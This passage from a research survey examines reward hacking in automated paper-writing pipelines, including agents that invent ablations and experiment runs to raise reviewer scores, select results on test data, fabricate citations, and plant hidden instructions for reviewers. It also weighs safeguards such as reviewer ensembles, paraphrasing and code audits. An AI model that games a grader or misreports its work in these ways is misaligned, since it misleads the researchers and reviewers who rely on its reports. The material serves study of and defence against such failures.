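The rubrics may have made this reward harder to exploit than an ordinary reviewer score. When the team removed the requirements specific to each goal and graded only by the general guidelines, the smaller writer reached 20.9% instead of 29.7%. An automated reviewer's overall rating is closer to grading by the general guidelines, since the reviewer has no list of what a particular paper should contain. But the evaluation also used the specific requirements, which favored the writer trained on them.

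### Essays revised against a judge

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, using scores and comments from a second instance of GPT-3.5 that acted as judge. Three people rated each version without seeing the others.

This was a revision loop rather than training, since no model's weights changed. It is still relevant because the writer adapted to a judge's score step by step through the conversation. It was also an early demonstration that a model's ratings of a text can stay high while human ratings fall. The judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and then leveled off, and the human ratings dropped in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

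Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and those scores stayed close to the human ratings. With the history included, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was large when the writer and the judge were given the same number of earlier rounds, and no longer statistically significant when they were given different numbers. The overrating therefore depended on the judge having the same history as the writer, rather than on the text of the essays alone.

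A pipeline can avoid this problem by giving its reviewer no memory of earlier versions, as *AppliedScientist* does. A grader used in training normally sees only the finished text, so any divergence during training must come from the text. The effect was also weaker with GPT-4, whose later essays received higher human ratings than its earlier ones.

### Habits that a flawed score can teach

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what a writing model learns from a flawed reward. They trained the base version of Qwen3-32B on creative writing, mostly in Chinese, with two kinds of reward model. One scored each text on its own. The other read two texts, wrote a critique, and scored them against each other.

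The model trained on individual scores wrote texts that were 45% longer than those of the model trained on comparisons. They contained seven times as much self-justification, meaning passages that explain how well the text meets the request. Such passages made up about 22% of the average text, compared with 4.5% for the model trained on comparisons. In a research paper, the equivalent would be sentences about how comprehensive the evaluation is.

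Some of the first model's output also degenerated into gibberish. The model still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, which was the highest score in the comparison, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 8.55. An evaluator the team had trained on human preferences gave it 2.83, well below the 3.84 it gave the model trained on comparisons. WritingBench was not used in training, so a benchmark outside the training process can also give a high score to a model with an obvious failure.

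The reward model that led to these problems was more accurate on fixed examples than the comparing model. It predicted which of two texts people preferred in 64.7% of cases on one test and 62.8% on another, compared with 57.5% and 54.8% for the comparing model. Accuracy on a fixed set predicted poorly what happened under optimization, as Rafailov and colleagues also found for direct alignment algorithms.

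The two training runs also used different algorithms, so the reward model may not be the only cause. The starting point also mattered, because when the team repeated the experiment with a model already fine-tuned on good examples, people saw little difference between the results. In 166 judgments, the model trained on comparisons won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times. CycleResearcher also began with fine-tuning on real papers, which may have protected it from a similar breakdown.

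Other rewards can make a text too short. *ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write artificial biology abstracts that researchers could share without exposing private data. Each abstract had to match eight requested attributes, such as the field, the organism and the type of experiment. The reward was the share of these attributes that another model identified correctly from the text.

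As training raised the reward, the abstracts got shorter. One was a single sentence about whether researchers could preserve the flexibility of nerve connections in fruit fly larvae. It scored 8 out of 8 even though it reported no findings and was not a usable abstract. A separate measure of similarity to real abstracts fell sharply.

The texts grew longer in Jia and colleagues' experiment because the reward model didn't penalize padding, and they shrank in Hu and colleagues' experiment because the reward didn't require a full abstract. A reviewer that reads whole papers would reject a one-sentence submission, so a writer trained on its score would have to exploit a less obvious omission in the scoring.

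Hu and colleagues largely solved the problem by also training the model to imitate its own earlier abstracts, each chosen as the highest-scoring of several candidates. The extra term in CycleResearcher's loss works similarly. Both methods keep the output in the form of an abstract or a paper, but neither ensures that the contents are true.

### Does post-training cause fabrication?

CycleResearcher invented its results because its developers told it to. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) examined whether rewards can lead a model to fabricate citations without such instructions, and registered the predictions before collecting any data.

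The main study tested 12 open models, with four versions from each of three families: a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, a version trained on preferences and the final release. Every version answered 900 questions on law, science and medicine under four prompts. On questions about real but rarely cited works, the estimated share of answers with a citation that was invented or didn't support the claim rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases.

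This rise doesn't show that rewards caused it. Base models included a citation in only 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final releases, so they had far fewer chances to get one wrong. The steepest increase also came with fine-tuning on example answers, when a model learns by imitation and receives no reward, so rewards can't have directly caused that increase.

Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise fastest on questions where a source exists but is hard to recall, because the incentive to fake a citation would be strongest there. Fabrication did not rise significantly faster on those questions than on questions about well-known works. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting the predicted effect. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83% but did not change the result.

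The prompt had a clearer effect. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in post-trained models but lowered it from 9% to below 1% in base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources produced less fabrication than asking for citations, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. But the post-trained models may simply have been following the instruction, supplying sources even when they had no real ones to give.

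Naboulsi also built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred answers from the trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A reviewer that counts references without checking them would reward fabrication, whatever first caused it. Weng and colleagues treat the number of references as a sign of quality. Their papers averaged 37.8 references, compared with 8.2 for The AI Scientist, although their writer worked from a supplied list and had less need to invent any.

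Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed their grader rewarded. They found that later versions from one reinforcement learning run tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones.

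## Reports and audits of working research pipelines

Checking a pipeline's papers against its code and logs is slow, and few developers publish what they find. Most published checks cover only a few papers. They also describe pipelines as their developers ran them, without varying how hard the pipeline optimized for a reviewer's score.

### Invented ablations

The most direct report comes from Miyai and colleagues, whose system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a limitation, and edits the code until the new version outperforms the original. It then runs ablation studies to see how much each part of the method contributes, and a coding agent writes a paper about the results.

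The agent revises its draft in three rounds. In each round it corrects the paper's logic, formatting and figures, then responds to reviews from the automated reviewers of two versions of The AI Scientist, both running on GPT-4o. The experiments are over by this stage, so the agent cannot honestly supply new ones if a reviewer asks for them.

While Miyai and colleagues were developing their agent, a reviewer would sometimes comment that the ablation studies were insufficient. The agent often made some up for the next version, and the review score rose. Miyai and colleagues don't give a rate for these fabrications, the size of the score increase, or which reviewer's score it was. They note that the reviewer could not reliably detect the fabrications, and that a person would have had to check the result files by hand.

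As described, the loop passes on the reviewers' comments and does not choose between versions by score. In the rhetoric study, comments without selection hardly raised scores, but its rewriter had instructions to preserve the evidence. An agent that can add to the evidence may start fabricating after a single critical comment, without a long search for a high score.

### Two fixes and what remained

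Miyai and colleagues tried two fixes. They told the agent not to invent data or results when a reviewer asked for an experiment it didn't have. They also gave it a structured summary of the real results that described each setting and its outcome. The summary was particularly important because, despite the instruction, the agent still tended to invent results when it had too little information about the real ones.

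This suggests that some of the fabrication was done to fill gaps rather than to raise the reviewer's score. An agent that invented results only to raise the score would have had the same incentive with a full summary.

The revision prompt also tells the agent that, instead of inventing results, it should first try to present the missing experiment as a strength or a deliberate choice, and say that the experiment is outside the scope of the study only as a last resort. The agent's general instructions forbid a limitations section. The fix therefore replaces some false results with favorable framing, the kind of change that raised scores in the experiments on wording.

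The team then compared three finished papers with the code and results. None cited a nonexistent work or used an invalid method, such as one that leaked test data. But the papers described auxiliary experiments that were never run, and the team noted other mismatches in the margins. The first four examples below come from a paper on recognizing images that belong to none of the known classes, and the last from a paper on detecting a language model's training data.

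| Statement in the paper | What the team's notes say |
|---|---|
| The study also tried a second scoring method | Nobody ran this experiment |
| Results are averages over three runs, with significance tests and confidence intervals | The experiment ran once |
| Training used 16 images per class | It used one |
| One ablation replaced a changing training schedule with fixed weights | The experiment reversed the schedule |
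| The method combines scores at several time scales | The code includes this step, but the experiment did not use it |

The invented runs in the second row would address a common objection, that a paper relies on single runs without error bars. Two of three reviewers raised this objection to a paper that Miyai and colleagues had submitted to Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems write and review the papers. That paper came from an earlier version of the system and covered the same topic. It is unclear whether the reviewers inside the loop also raised the objection, so it is uncertain why the runs were invented.

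False statements of this kind appeared less often in the main results than in ablations and analyses. The team warns that even human reviewers may miss them there unless they check the draft carefully.

### Higher scores, more false claims

Miyai and colleagues also have some evidence on what would happen if a pipeline selected papers by score. Their system wrote 18 papers, six for each of three starting papers. DeepReviewer, which was not part of the loop, scored them 5.30 out of 10 on average. For each starting paper, a team member who knew it well read the six candidates, along with their code and results, and picked the best. The three chosen papers averaged 5.75, so the team's choices broadly agreed with DeepReviewer's scores.

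For one starting paper, though, the expert chose a candidate that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50. The team found more false numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers. Best-of-six selection by DeepReviewer would have kept the paper that scored 6.50.

This matches the worked example of best-of-n selection, where a draft with invented results is more likely to be selected. But half a point is a small difference, and the case involves only a few papers, judged by the people who built the system. It can't show how often higher scores go with more false claims, or that optimizing for DeepReviewer's score produced the false claims here, since DeepReviewer did not guide the revisions.

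### Choosing results after seeing the test data

Pipelines also optimize other numbers before they write the paper. Jr. AI Scientist has up to 50 attempts to beat the original method's performance. In one project, the task was to tell images of known classes from images of unknown ones, and the test code put only one kind in each batch. The agent often adjusted the scores using each batch's statistics, which gave the method information about the answer and raised its performance for an invalid reason. A reviewer would have to know how the test code forms its batches to see the problem.

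*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a more systematic audit of two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. One of the audit's experiments tested whether the systems choose which results to report after seeing the test data. Machine learning researchers train a model on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part, the validation set, and keep a third, the test set, for a final check. If they choose the version with the best test result, that result is partly luck, and the paper overstates how well the method works.

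The auditors collected 20 projects from each system and took five candidate experiments from each project, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test performance. They then copied each set and reversed the test results in the copy, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test result. Each system's own selection step chose from both versions ten times. A system that ignored test results would have made the same choices in both.

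| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Test results influenced both systems' choices. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose the lowest-ranked candidate from the original sets, but chose it about half the time when that candidate had the best test result. The reversed sets are artificial, and in ordinary projects the candidate with the best validation result will often have the best test result too. The experiment therefore shows that the bias exists, but does not measure how much it inflates the results in a typical paper.

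The scores in this experiment came from the systems' internal judgments of experiments, not from a reviewer of finished papers. But optimizing for internal scores can add to the effects of optimizing for a reviewer's score. A pipeline that reports its luckiest test result gives the reviewer a stronger-looking paper, and the paper may not mention the discarded attempts.

In another experiment, the auditors secretly gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so an honest method should reach at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. In 5 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist-v2 used only part of the data or made up its own dataset. Four of those runs reported accuracies between 97% and 100%, which would look like a breakthrough in a manuscript, and the papers did not always disclose the change of data.

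The auditors looked for deliberate leakage of test data and did not find it. They attribute the substitutions to internal feedback that favored quick routes to high performance. The numbers were inflated without prompting from a reviewer, so a pipeline's papers can contain serious errors even before anyone optimizes them for a reviewer's score.

### What the manuscript leaves out

The same auditors tested whether a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect four faults: an unsuitable benchmark, leakage of test data into training, a misleading choice of metric, and selection on test results. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

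| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection on test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the papers, the model was barely more accurate than a coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faulty projects it caught with the share of its warnings that were correct, was 0.48, while random guessing would score about 0.50 here. With logs and code, F1 rose to 0.75. Liu and colleagues report slightly different accuracies for this audit, 53.7% without logs and code and 81.5% with them, which support the same conclusion.

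The audit's design partly guaranteed the result of this comparison. The two systems rarely or never leaked data or misused metrics on their own, so the auditors planted these faults in existing projects. To plant a leak, for example, they edited the code and changed the logs to match. If the paper stayed the same, someone reading it could not detect the leak. But detection accuracy was also close to chance for selection on test results, which the systems did on their own.

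The result matters for every reviewer score that depends on the manuscript alone. Suppose one pipeline tries five methods, looks at their test results and reports the best, while another tries a single method and gets the same numbers. If the two papers read the same, no reviewer can consistently score them differently. Even a more capable reviewer can only notice faults that show in the text, such as through an implausibly high accuracy. A pipeline that revises its papers until the reviewer stops objecting may remove these signs without fixing the faults.

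Newer models than Gemini 2.5 Flash probably pick up more of the traces, but models have struggled to find even errors that are visible in a manuscript. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark of published papers with errors serious enough for a formal correction. No model found more than 21.1% of the errors, and at most 6.1% of the problems a model reported matched a known error. Repeated runs rarely found the same errors. Access to the code helps, but in another study the paper cites, the best models found only 46.7% of the real discrepancies between papers and their code.

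### Errors in the audits

With logs and code, the auditors' model caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. That result is useful on a balanced test set, but if only one paper in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would have it.

The Agents4Science conference also published AI-written code audits, one of which contains an obvious error. In that audit, *Code Audit Report* (2025), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code rated a submission high risk. The submission was a study in which automated reviewers gave acceptable scores to wholly fabricated papers. Claude Code found sound reasons for concern, since the files contained no experimental results, only a link to an outside site, and no code for calculating the paper's statistics.

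Claude Code also flagged as critical the submission's use of models that supposedly did not exist, including GPT-5 and o3. Both existed, and GPT-5 was one of the conference's own reviewers. According to the audit, the code looks like a genuine implementation and probably could produce such papers. The "high risk" rating meant that nobody could verify the results from the submitted files, not that the results were false. Counting such ratings would therefore overstate the number of false papers.

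Human checks can remove mistakes of this kind. *ScientistOne* (2026), which presents another automated research system, describes a mostly automated audit that compared reported scores with the results of new runs, looked for violations of the task's rules, verified references and checked that the described method matched the code. People reviewed every problem that the first three checks flagged and removed a few false alarms. They reviewed only a sample of the model's judgments about whether the method matched the code.

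This procedure makes the reported problems more trustworthy, but it can't find problems that the automated checks missed, so the human-reviewed counts from the first three checks are best read as minimums.

### Ratings and integrity problems

The largest human audit found fewer integrity problems in papers with higher ratings. For *FARS*, 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the system's papers. Unlike ordinary referees, they had each paper's code, logs and raw data, and were told to check its claims against them. They rated the papers on the ICLR scale, where 6 is the acceptance threshold, and separately flagged integrity problems such as invented results, nonexistent references or methods that did not match the code.

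The reviewers flagged problems in 39 of the 140 papers (28%). The table shows how often they flagged problems at each rating, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Rating | Reviews | Reviews with an integrity flag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 10 | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 27 | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 9 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 2.0% |

No paper received an 8 or a 10. Selecting papers by these ratings would have reduced the share of flagged reviews from 17% overall to 2% at the highest rating given. In Jr. AI Scientist, higher scores were associated with more false claims. The most important difference is probably that the *FARS* reviewers could see the evidence behind the papers, whereas DeepReviewer could not.

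The same person gave the rating and the flag, so the relation may look stronger than it would with independent ratings. A reviewer who found invented results would lower the rating. The table therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer who saw only the manuscript would have given those papers low scores.

*FARS* compares these ratings with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores only in aggregate. The human ratings averaged 3.23 and the automated scores 5.00, yet 16 papers had an average human rating of 6, mostly from a single reviewer, while only 3 reached 6 with the automated reviewer. Comparing each paper's automated score with its integrity flags would be more useful and fairly easy, because *FARS* has released the papers and nearly all of the reviews.

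Human reviewers with full access also missed problems or disagreed about what counted as a violation. The 47 flags fell on 39 papers, so at most eight papers were flagged by more than one reviewer, although 95 papers had two or three reviewers. In total, 124 reviews (44%) mentioned at least one problem from the audit's list, but many reviewers treated it as an ordinary weakness instead of flagging it.

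The audit also roughly indicates how often a pipeline invents results before anyone optimizes its papers for a reviewer score. *FARS* does not revise finished papers to raise a score. It uses an automated reviewer to approve research proposals, and its writing stage checks numbers against the source files. Even so, 21 of the 282 reviews (7%) described fabricated results, and 16 of those 21 (6% of all reviews) also carried a formal flag. Both rates are close to the 5% of drafts assumed in the worked example of best-of-n selection. Systems without such checks may well have a higher rate.

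### From cases to rates

Rates from other audits vary widely. Liu and colleagues describe an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist in which coding errors stopped 5 of 12 experiments, and 4 of the 7 resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. They also cite a benchmark that puts models in research-integrity dilemmas, where 34.2% of 231 runs failed or produced flawed output. These figures cover different systems and tasks and use different definitions, so they can't be combined into one estimate.

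At least two of the three finished papers from Jr. AI Scientist described experiments that never took place. An expert had picked these three as the best of six after looking at the code and results. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the system's papers with such fabrications would run from about 9% to 99%. Developers who look for fabrication and publish what they find may be unusual, so a lack of such reports about other pipelines is not evidence that their papers are sound.

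Case reports show more about how the failure happens. In Jr. AI Scientist, a reviewer asked for an experiment, the agent fabricated one, and the score went up. The same could happen in any pipeline where the reviewer reads only the manuscript and the writing agent can't run the experiments the reviewer requests. An agent that can run new experiments, as in *AppliedScientist*, can at least respond honestly.

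The reports don't show how much optimization it takes for fabrication to begin. Every paper from Jr. AI Scientist went through three rounds of revision, and the team did not publish an audit of the intermediate versions. The team also had no comparison group that revised without reviews. Luo, Huang and colleagues saw signs of fabricated data in models that revised papers without any reviewer score to raise, so some of the fabrication would probably have occurred anyway.

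Researchers would have to audit papers at several levels of optimization to measure the effect. If 6% of papers contained invented results at the start, they would need about 350 papers at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 12%. Each *FARS* paper cost about $1,120 to produce, so two levels would cost nearly $800,000, excluding the audits. Following the same papers from round to round would require fewer papers and would also show in which round the first invented result appears.

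## Safeguards and what they have been shown to do

A safeguard that works on ordinary papers may fail once a pipeline optimizes against it, just as an automated reviewer's agreement with human judgments may weaken under optimization. Researchers have tested a few safeguards under these conditions, but mostly on reward models rather than on reviewers of whole papers. The evidence for the other safeguards comes from unoptimized papers or from developers' own accounts.

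### Stopping earlier

Generating fewer drafts or running fewer revision rounds limits a Goodhart effect whatever its cause, but it is hard to know when to stop. Some loops stop when the score reaches a threshold, such as 8 in *ScientistTwo*.

A threshold is a poor guide because it relies on the score that the loop is raising. In *AppliedScientist*, the best revision of every paper reached 6 with the guiding reviewer, so a threshold of 6 would no longer have distinguished between the papers.

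A paper can also pass by luck. In the experiment by Hatzel and colleagues, scores rose between the first and last reviews for 27% of unedited papers and fell for 28%. With ten rounds of cosmetic edits, scores rose for 36% and fell for 22%, so many of those rises would probably have happened without the edits. A loop that stops at the first passing score gives a paper several chances to pass by luck. If a paper has a 25% chance of passing each review without improving, its chance of passing at least once in four rounds is 68%.

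A threshold also gives the most revision rounds to the papers with the lowest initial scores. If those papers have the most serious flaws, the loop most heavily optimizes the papers that would do the most damage if they passed undeservedly.

A held-out measure is a better guide because it can show when the gains stop being real. Aouad and colleagues used one in their experiments with reward models. For each proxy, they tried different numbers of candidates on prompts kept out of training and picked the number at which the gold reward peaked. Developers of a paper-writing system have no gold model, but they could run the loop for many rounds on a sample of papers, audit the version from each round, and apply the best stopping point to later papers. No known pipeline has set its number of rounds this way.

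A cheaper safeguard is a held-out reviewer, which developers don't use to train the writing model. Goel and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training a model that writes research plans, but experts didn't rate any later versions, so the study can't show that stopping there prevented a decline. A held-out reviewer also loses its independence once developers use it to choose among many versions. A KL penalty doesn't avoid this problem, because developers still have to choose its strength.

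### Using several reviewers

If one reviewer overrates a draft because of a quirk, other reviewers may not. In 2023, two groups tested this idea on reward models under heavy optimization.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies these rules to made-up ratings from five paper reviewers, and the third rule subtracts half the variance.

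| Draft | Ratings | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fools four reviewers | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B: fools none | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C: fools all five | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The mean ranks draft A above draft B, while the other two rules rank B higher because they penalize disagreement. None of the three rules helps against draft C.

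Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the gold measure. They also ran a version with a quarter of the training labels reversed, to imitate disagreement among human raters. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, the gold score did not decline under either of the two cautious rules, but it did under the mean when the labels were noisy. The ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times as large and made the final result considerably worse.

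Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about reward model ensembles in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning with ensembles whose models also had separate pretraining runs. All the models were about equally accurate on ordinary examples, but two with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Ensembles with separate pretraining were more robust to optimization.

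Even these ensembles did not prevent reward hacking, because their members shared some errors. Language models optimized against them wrote summaries that were too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured summary quality, and chatbots optimized against them overused formulaic answers.

Much of the later work aimed to reduce the compute that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a single network with three scoring heads, and *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that average several models' parameters or combine specialized components. However, using less compute does not necessarily make an ensemble's members more independent, and their lack of independence limits the benefit.

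If all reviewers' errors have the same variance and any two reviewers' errors correlate at ρ, the average of k reviewers is as accurate as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, five reviewers are worth 2.3 independent ones, twenty are worth 3.0, and no number is worth more than 3.3. This is consistent with Mueller's finding that eight models were worth at most three people. Averaging helps less under optimization, because errors specific to one reviewer partly cancel and the highest-scoring drafts exploit the errors that reviewers share.

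*SafeReview* (2026) later tested paper reviewers against instructions hidden in the manuscript rather than rewriting, using a model trained with reinforcement learning to write them. The review system was vulnerable even though it combined the scores of four reviewers. Training the reviewer alongside the attacker helped only slightly. Against three attackers, the false-positive rate was 37% to 45%, compared with 41% to 47% for a defense that did not adapt.

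Changing the review form doesn't seem to help much either. Yang and colleagues took papers that their gaming system had optimized under ICLR guidelines and had the same model review them under the guidelines of two other conferences. The optimization raised scores by 1.20 points on ICLR's 1-to-10 scale, and by 0.60 and 0.53 points on the others' 1-to-6 scales. The three gains are similar as a share of each scale's range. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey, concludes that keeping the reviewer secret makes optimization harder but doesn't prevent it, because models share preferences.

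### Rewording the paper before review

Another safeguard is to have a model reword the manuscript before the reviewer scores it, to remove phrases that happen to raise the score. Kaneko tried this on the abstracts from the guided search, and the paraphrasing removed part of the score increase.

A conference would not know which passage an author had optimized, so Kaneko also tried paraphrasing up to ten random paragraphs elsewhere in the paper. This lowered scores less, though the effect grew with the number of paragraphs. Any effect is surprising, since the optimized abstract stayed the same. Some of the gain apparently depended on how the abstract combined with the exact text around it. A search that keeps the highest of many scores selects for such accidental combinations, and almost any change to the text can undo them.

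The papers in this test had been heavily optimized, but the search ended before the paraphrasing began. If a pipeline paraphrased every draft before review, the search would favor whatever still raised the score after paraphrasing, such as bolder claims about the same results. A good paraphrase also preserves meaning, so it leaves false claims and invented results in place.

Kaneko also noticed that the more a paper's score had risen, the harder the text of its review tended to be for a language model to predict. This could be a warning sign, but the effect was slight, and the study did not test it as a way of detecting optimized papers.

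### Checking claims against the evidence

More reviewers and fresh wording don't help if nobody checks whether an experiment took place. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system for machine learning research that includes such checks. One model, the executor, does the research and writes the paper. A second model, by default from a different family, reviews and scores the work. The loop ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 and no critical objections remain, or after four rounds.

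Yang, Li and Li report that the executor in ARIS "will use various methods to deceive the reviewers" to raise its score as quickly as possible. They give no transcripts or counts, so it is unknown how often this happens. They list examples from users' reports and their own debugging: reference answers that a model had made up, metrics scaled by the model's own predictions, and claims that the output files did not support. In Jr. AI Scientist, the agent invented ablations at a stage when it could no longer run any. ARIS can run new experiments during revision, so being able to answer a reviewer honestly is evidently not enough to prevent deception.

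ARIS restricts what the executor can tell the reviewer. The executor passes on the locations of the files and the purpose of the review, but not its own summary, so the reviewer has to read the work itself. The system then audits the paper in three stages:

1. **Code and results.** A reviewer reads the evaluation code and output files. It looks for made-up reference answers, metrics scaled by the model's own predictions, reported numbers that don't match the files, metrics that the code defines but never runs, and conclusions that go beyond the experiments.
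2. **Claims.** The system labels each claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated. If the first stage found a failure, the affected claims can't count as fully supported until someone resolves it.
3. **Manuscript.** A new reviewer with no memory of the project compares the paper's numbers with the raw results and settings. It also checks whether the paper reports only the luckiest run.

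The third stage targets mismatches between paper and experiment like those Miyai and colleagues found in Jr. AI Scientist's papers. Their fixes changed the instructions and information given to the writer, whereas ARIS also checks the writer's output.

The design still has gaps. A failure in the first stage triggers a warning but doesn't stop the pipeline. The audits rely on files the executor produced, so consistent but false output files might pass. During paper writing, the reviewer by default reads only the manuscript, so its score may not reflect what the audits found.

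Yang, Li and Li documented one overnight run in which ARIS completed four rounds of review and revision in about eight hours, launched more than 20 experiments, and removed claims that the evidence did not support. The reviewer score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. The removed claims are a good sign, because a loop that only made the paper more persuasive would probably have kept them. But the run had no second measure of quality and no comparison without the audits. The developers decline to generalize from a single paper and say the run is not evidence that a reviewer from another model family works better.

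ARIS's developers warn that its review loop can overfit to the reviewer's preferences, for example if the reviewer keeps demanding a particular method, and that too many rounds can make a paper worse. They report no measurements of such a decline. A prototype feature could add to the pressure to overfit, since it looks for points where review scores stop rising and proposes changes to ARIS's prompts and stopping rules. Users decide whether to accept these changes.

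The team has outlined a controlled benchmark with at least 12 paper drafts and three blinded raters. It would compare pairings of writing and reviewing models, but it would not show whether the audits work, because no condition removes them. In the audit of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, access to logs and code helped a model detect faults, but nobody had optimized the audited papers to pass an audit.

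### Scoring only soundness

An overall rating can rise because a paper seems clearer or more exciting. *PaperCritic* trains a reviewer to list only reasons to doubt a paper's main claims, instead of giving a rating. A criticism is sound if its premises are correct according to the paper or knowledge in the field. It is substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold.

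The team collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions, some from human referees and some from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 labeled 27% of them both sound and substantive, and 45% unsound. On a sample of 226 criticisms, its labels agreed with those of three experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The team first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate the good criticisms, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. The reward was the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's criticisms that are sound and substantive, and recall R is the share of the known good criticisms that it covers. When the team left recall out of the reward, the model could do well by making only safe criticisms, so precision rose to 65% but recall fell to 10%.

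The table gives averages over 100 test papers, with GPT-5.4 as the grader.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 4-billion-parameter model | 47.4% | 51.4% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0% | 55.2% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 73.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.0% | 49.4% | 28.9% |

The trained model's result is impressive for such a small model, although its lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance. Opus 5 covered far more of the known concerns, so it may be the better choice for a pipeline that must not miss a serious flaw. Seven experts each compared the trained model's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred the trained model's.

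All of these tests used ordinary papers, and it is unknown how well such a reviewer would judge papers optimized to satisfy it. The gaming experiment by Yang and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. The reviewers' praise grew stronger in 86% of rounds, while their criticism softened in 68% and became harsher in the rest, so a score based only on criticism would have been harder to raise steadily. The advantage might be modest, though, because over the whole process criticism softened by more than 80% as much as praise grew.

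Asking an ordinary reviewer for a soundness rating is not enough, because those ratings also rose in the experiments that changed only the wording. The definition of a sound criticism also has a weakness when the reviewer sees only the manuscript. If a reviewer correctly objects that a paper has no ablation study and the pipeline then invents one, the objection no longer matches the manuscript, so repeating it would count as an error.

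A narrow score can also distort aspects of the work that it doesn't measure. If a pipeline optimized for soundness alone, the easiest way to avoid doubts about a paper's main claims would be to claim very little, much as Hu and colleagues' model learned to write one-sentence abstracts. The pipeline would therefore need a separate measure of importance.

*PaperCritic* was itself trained by optimizing against other models' judgments, and this changed the reviewer's style. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its criticisms before reinforcement learning and in 72% of them afterward. Criticisms with the phrase were more likely to count as sound. This may be because a question asserts less than a statement and so has fewer premises that could be false, but the team does not settle on a cause.

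The quality of the judge also mattered. When the team used a weaker model to judge soundness during training, whose verdicts were essentially unrelated to GPT-5.4's, precision on the test papers was 20.4%, compared with 47.4% for the main version. Both versions used the same definition of soundness.
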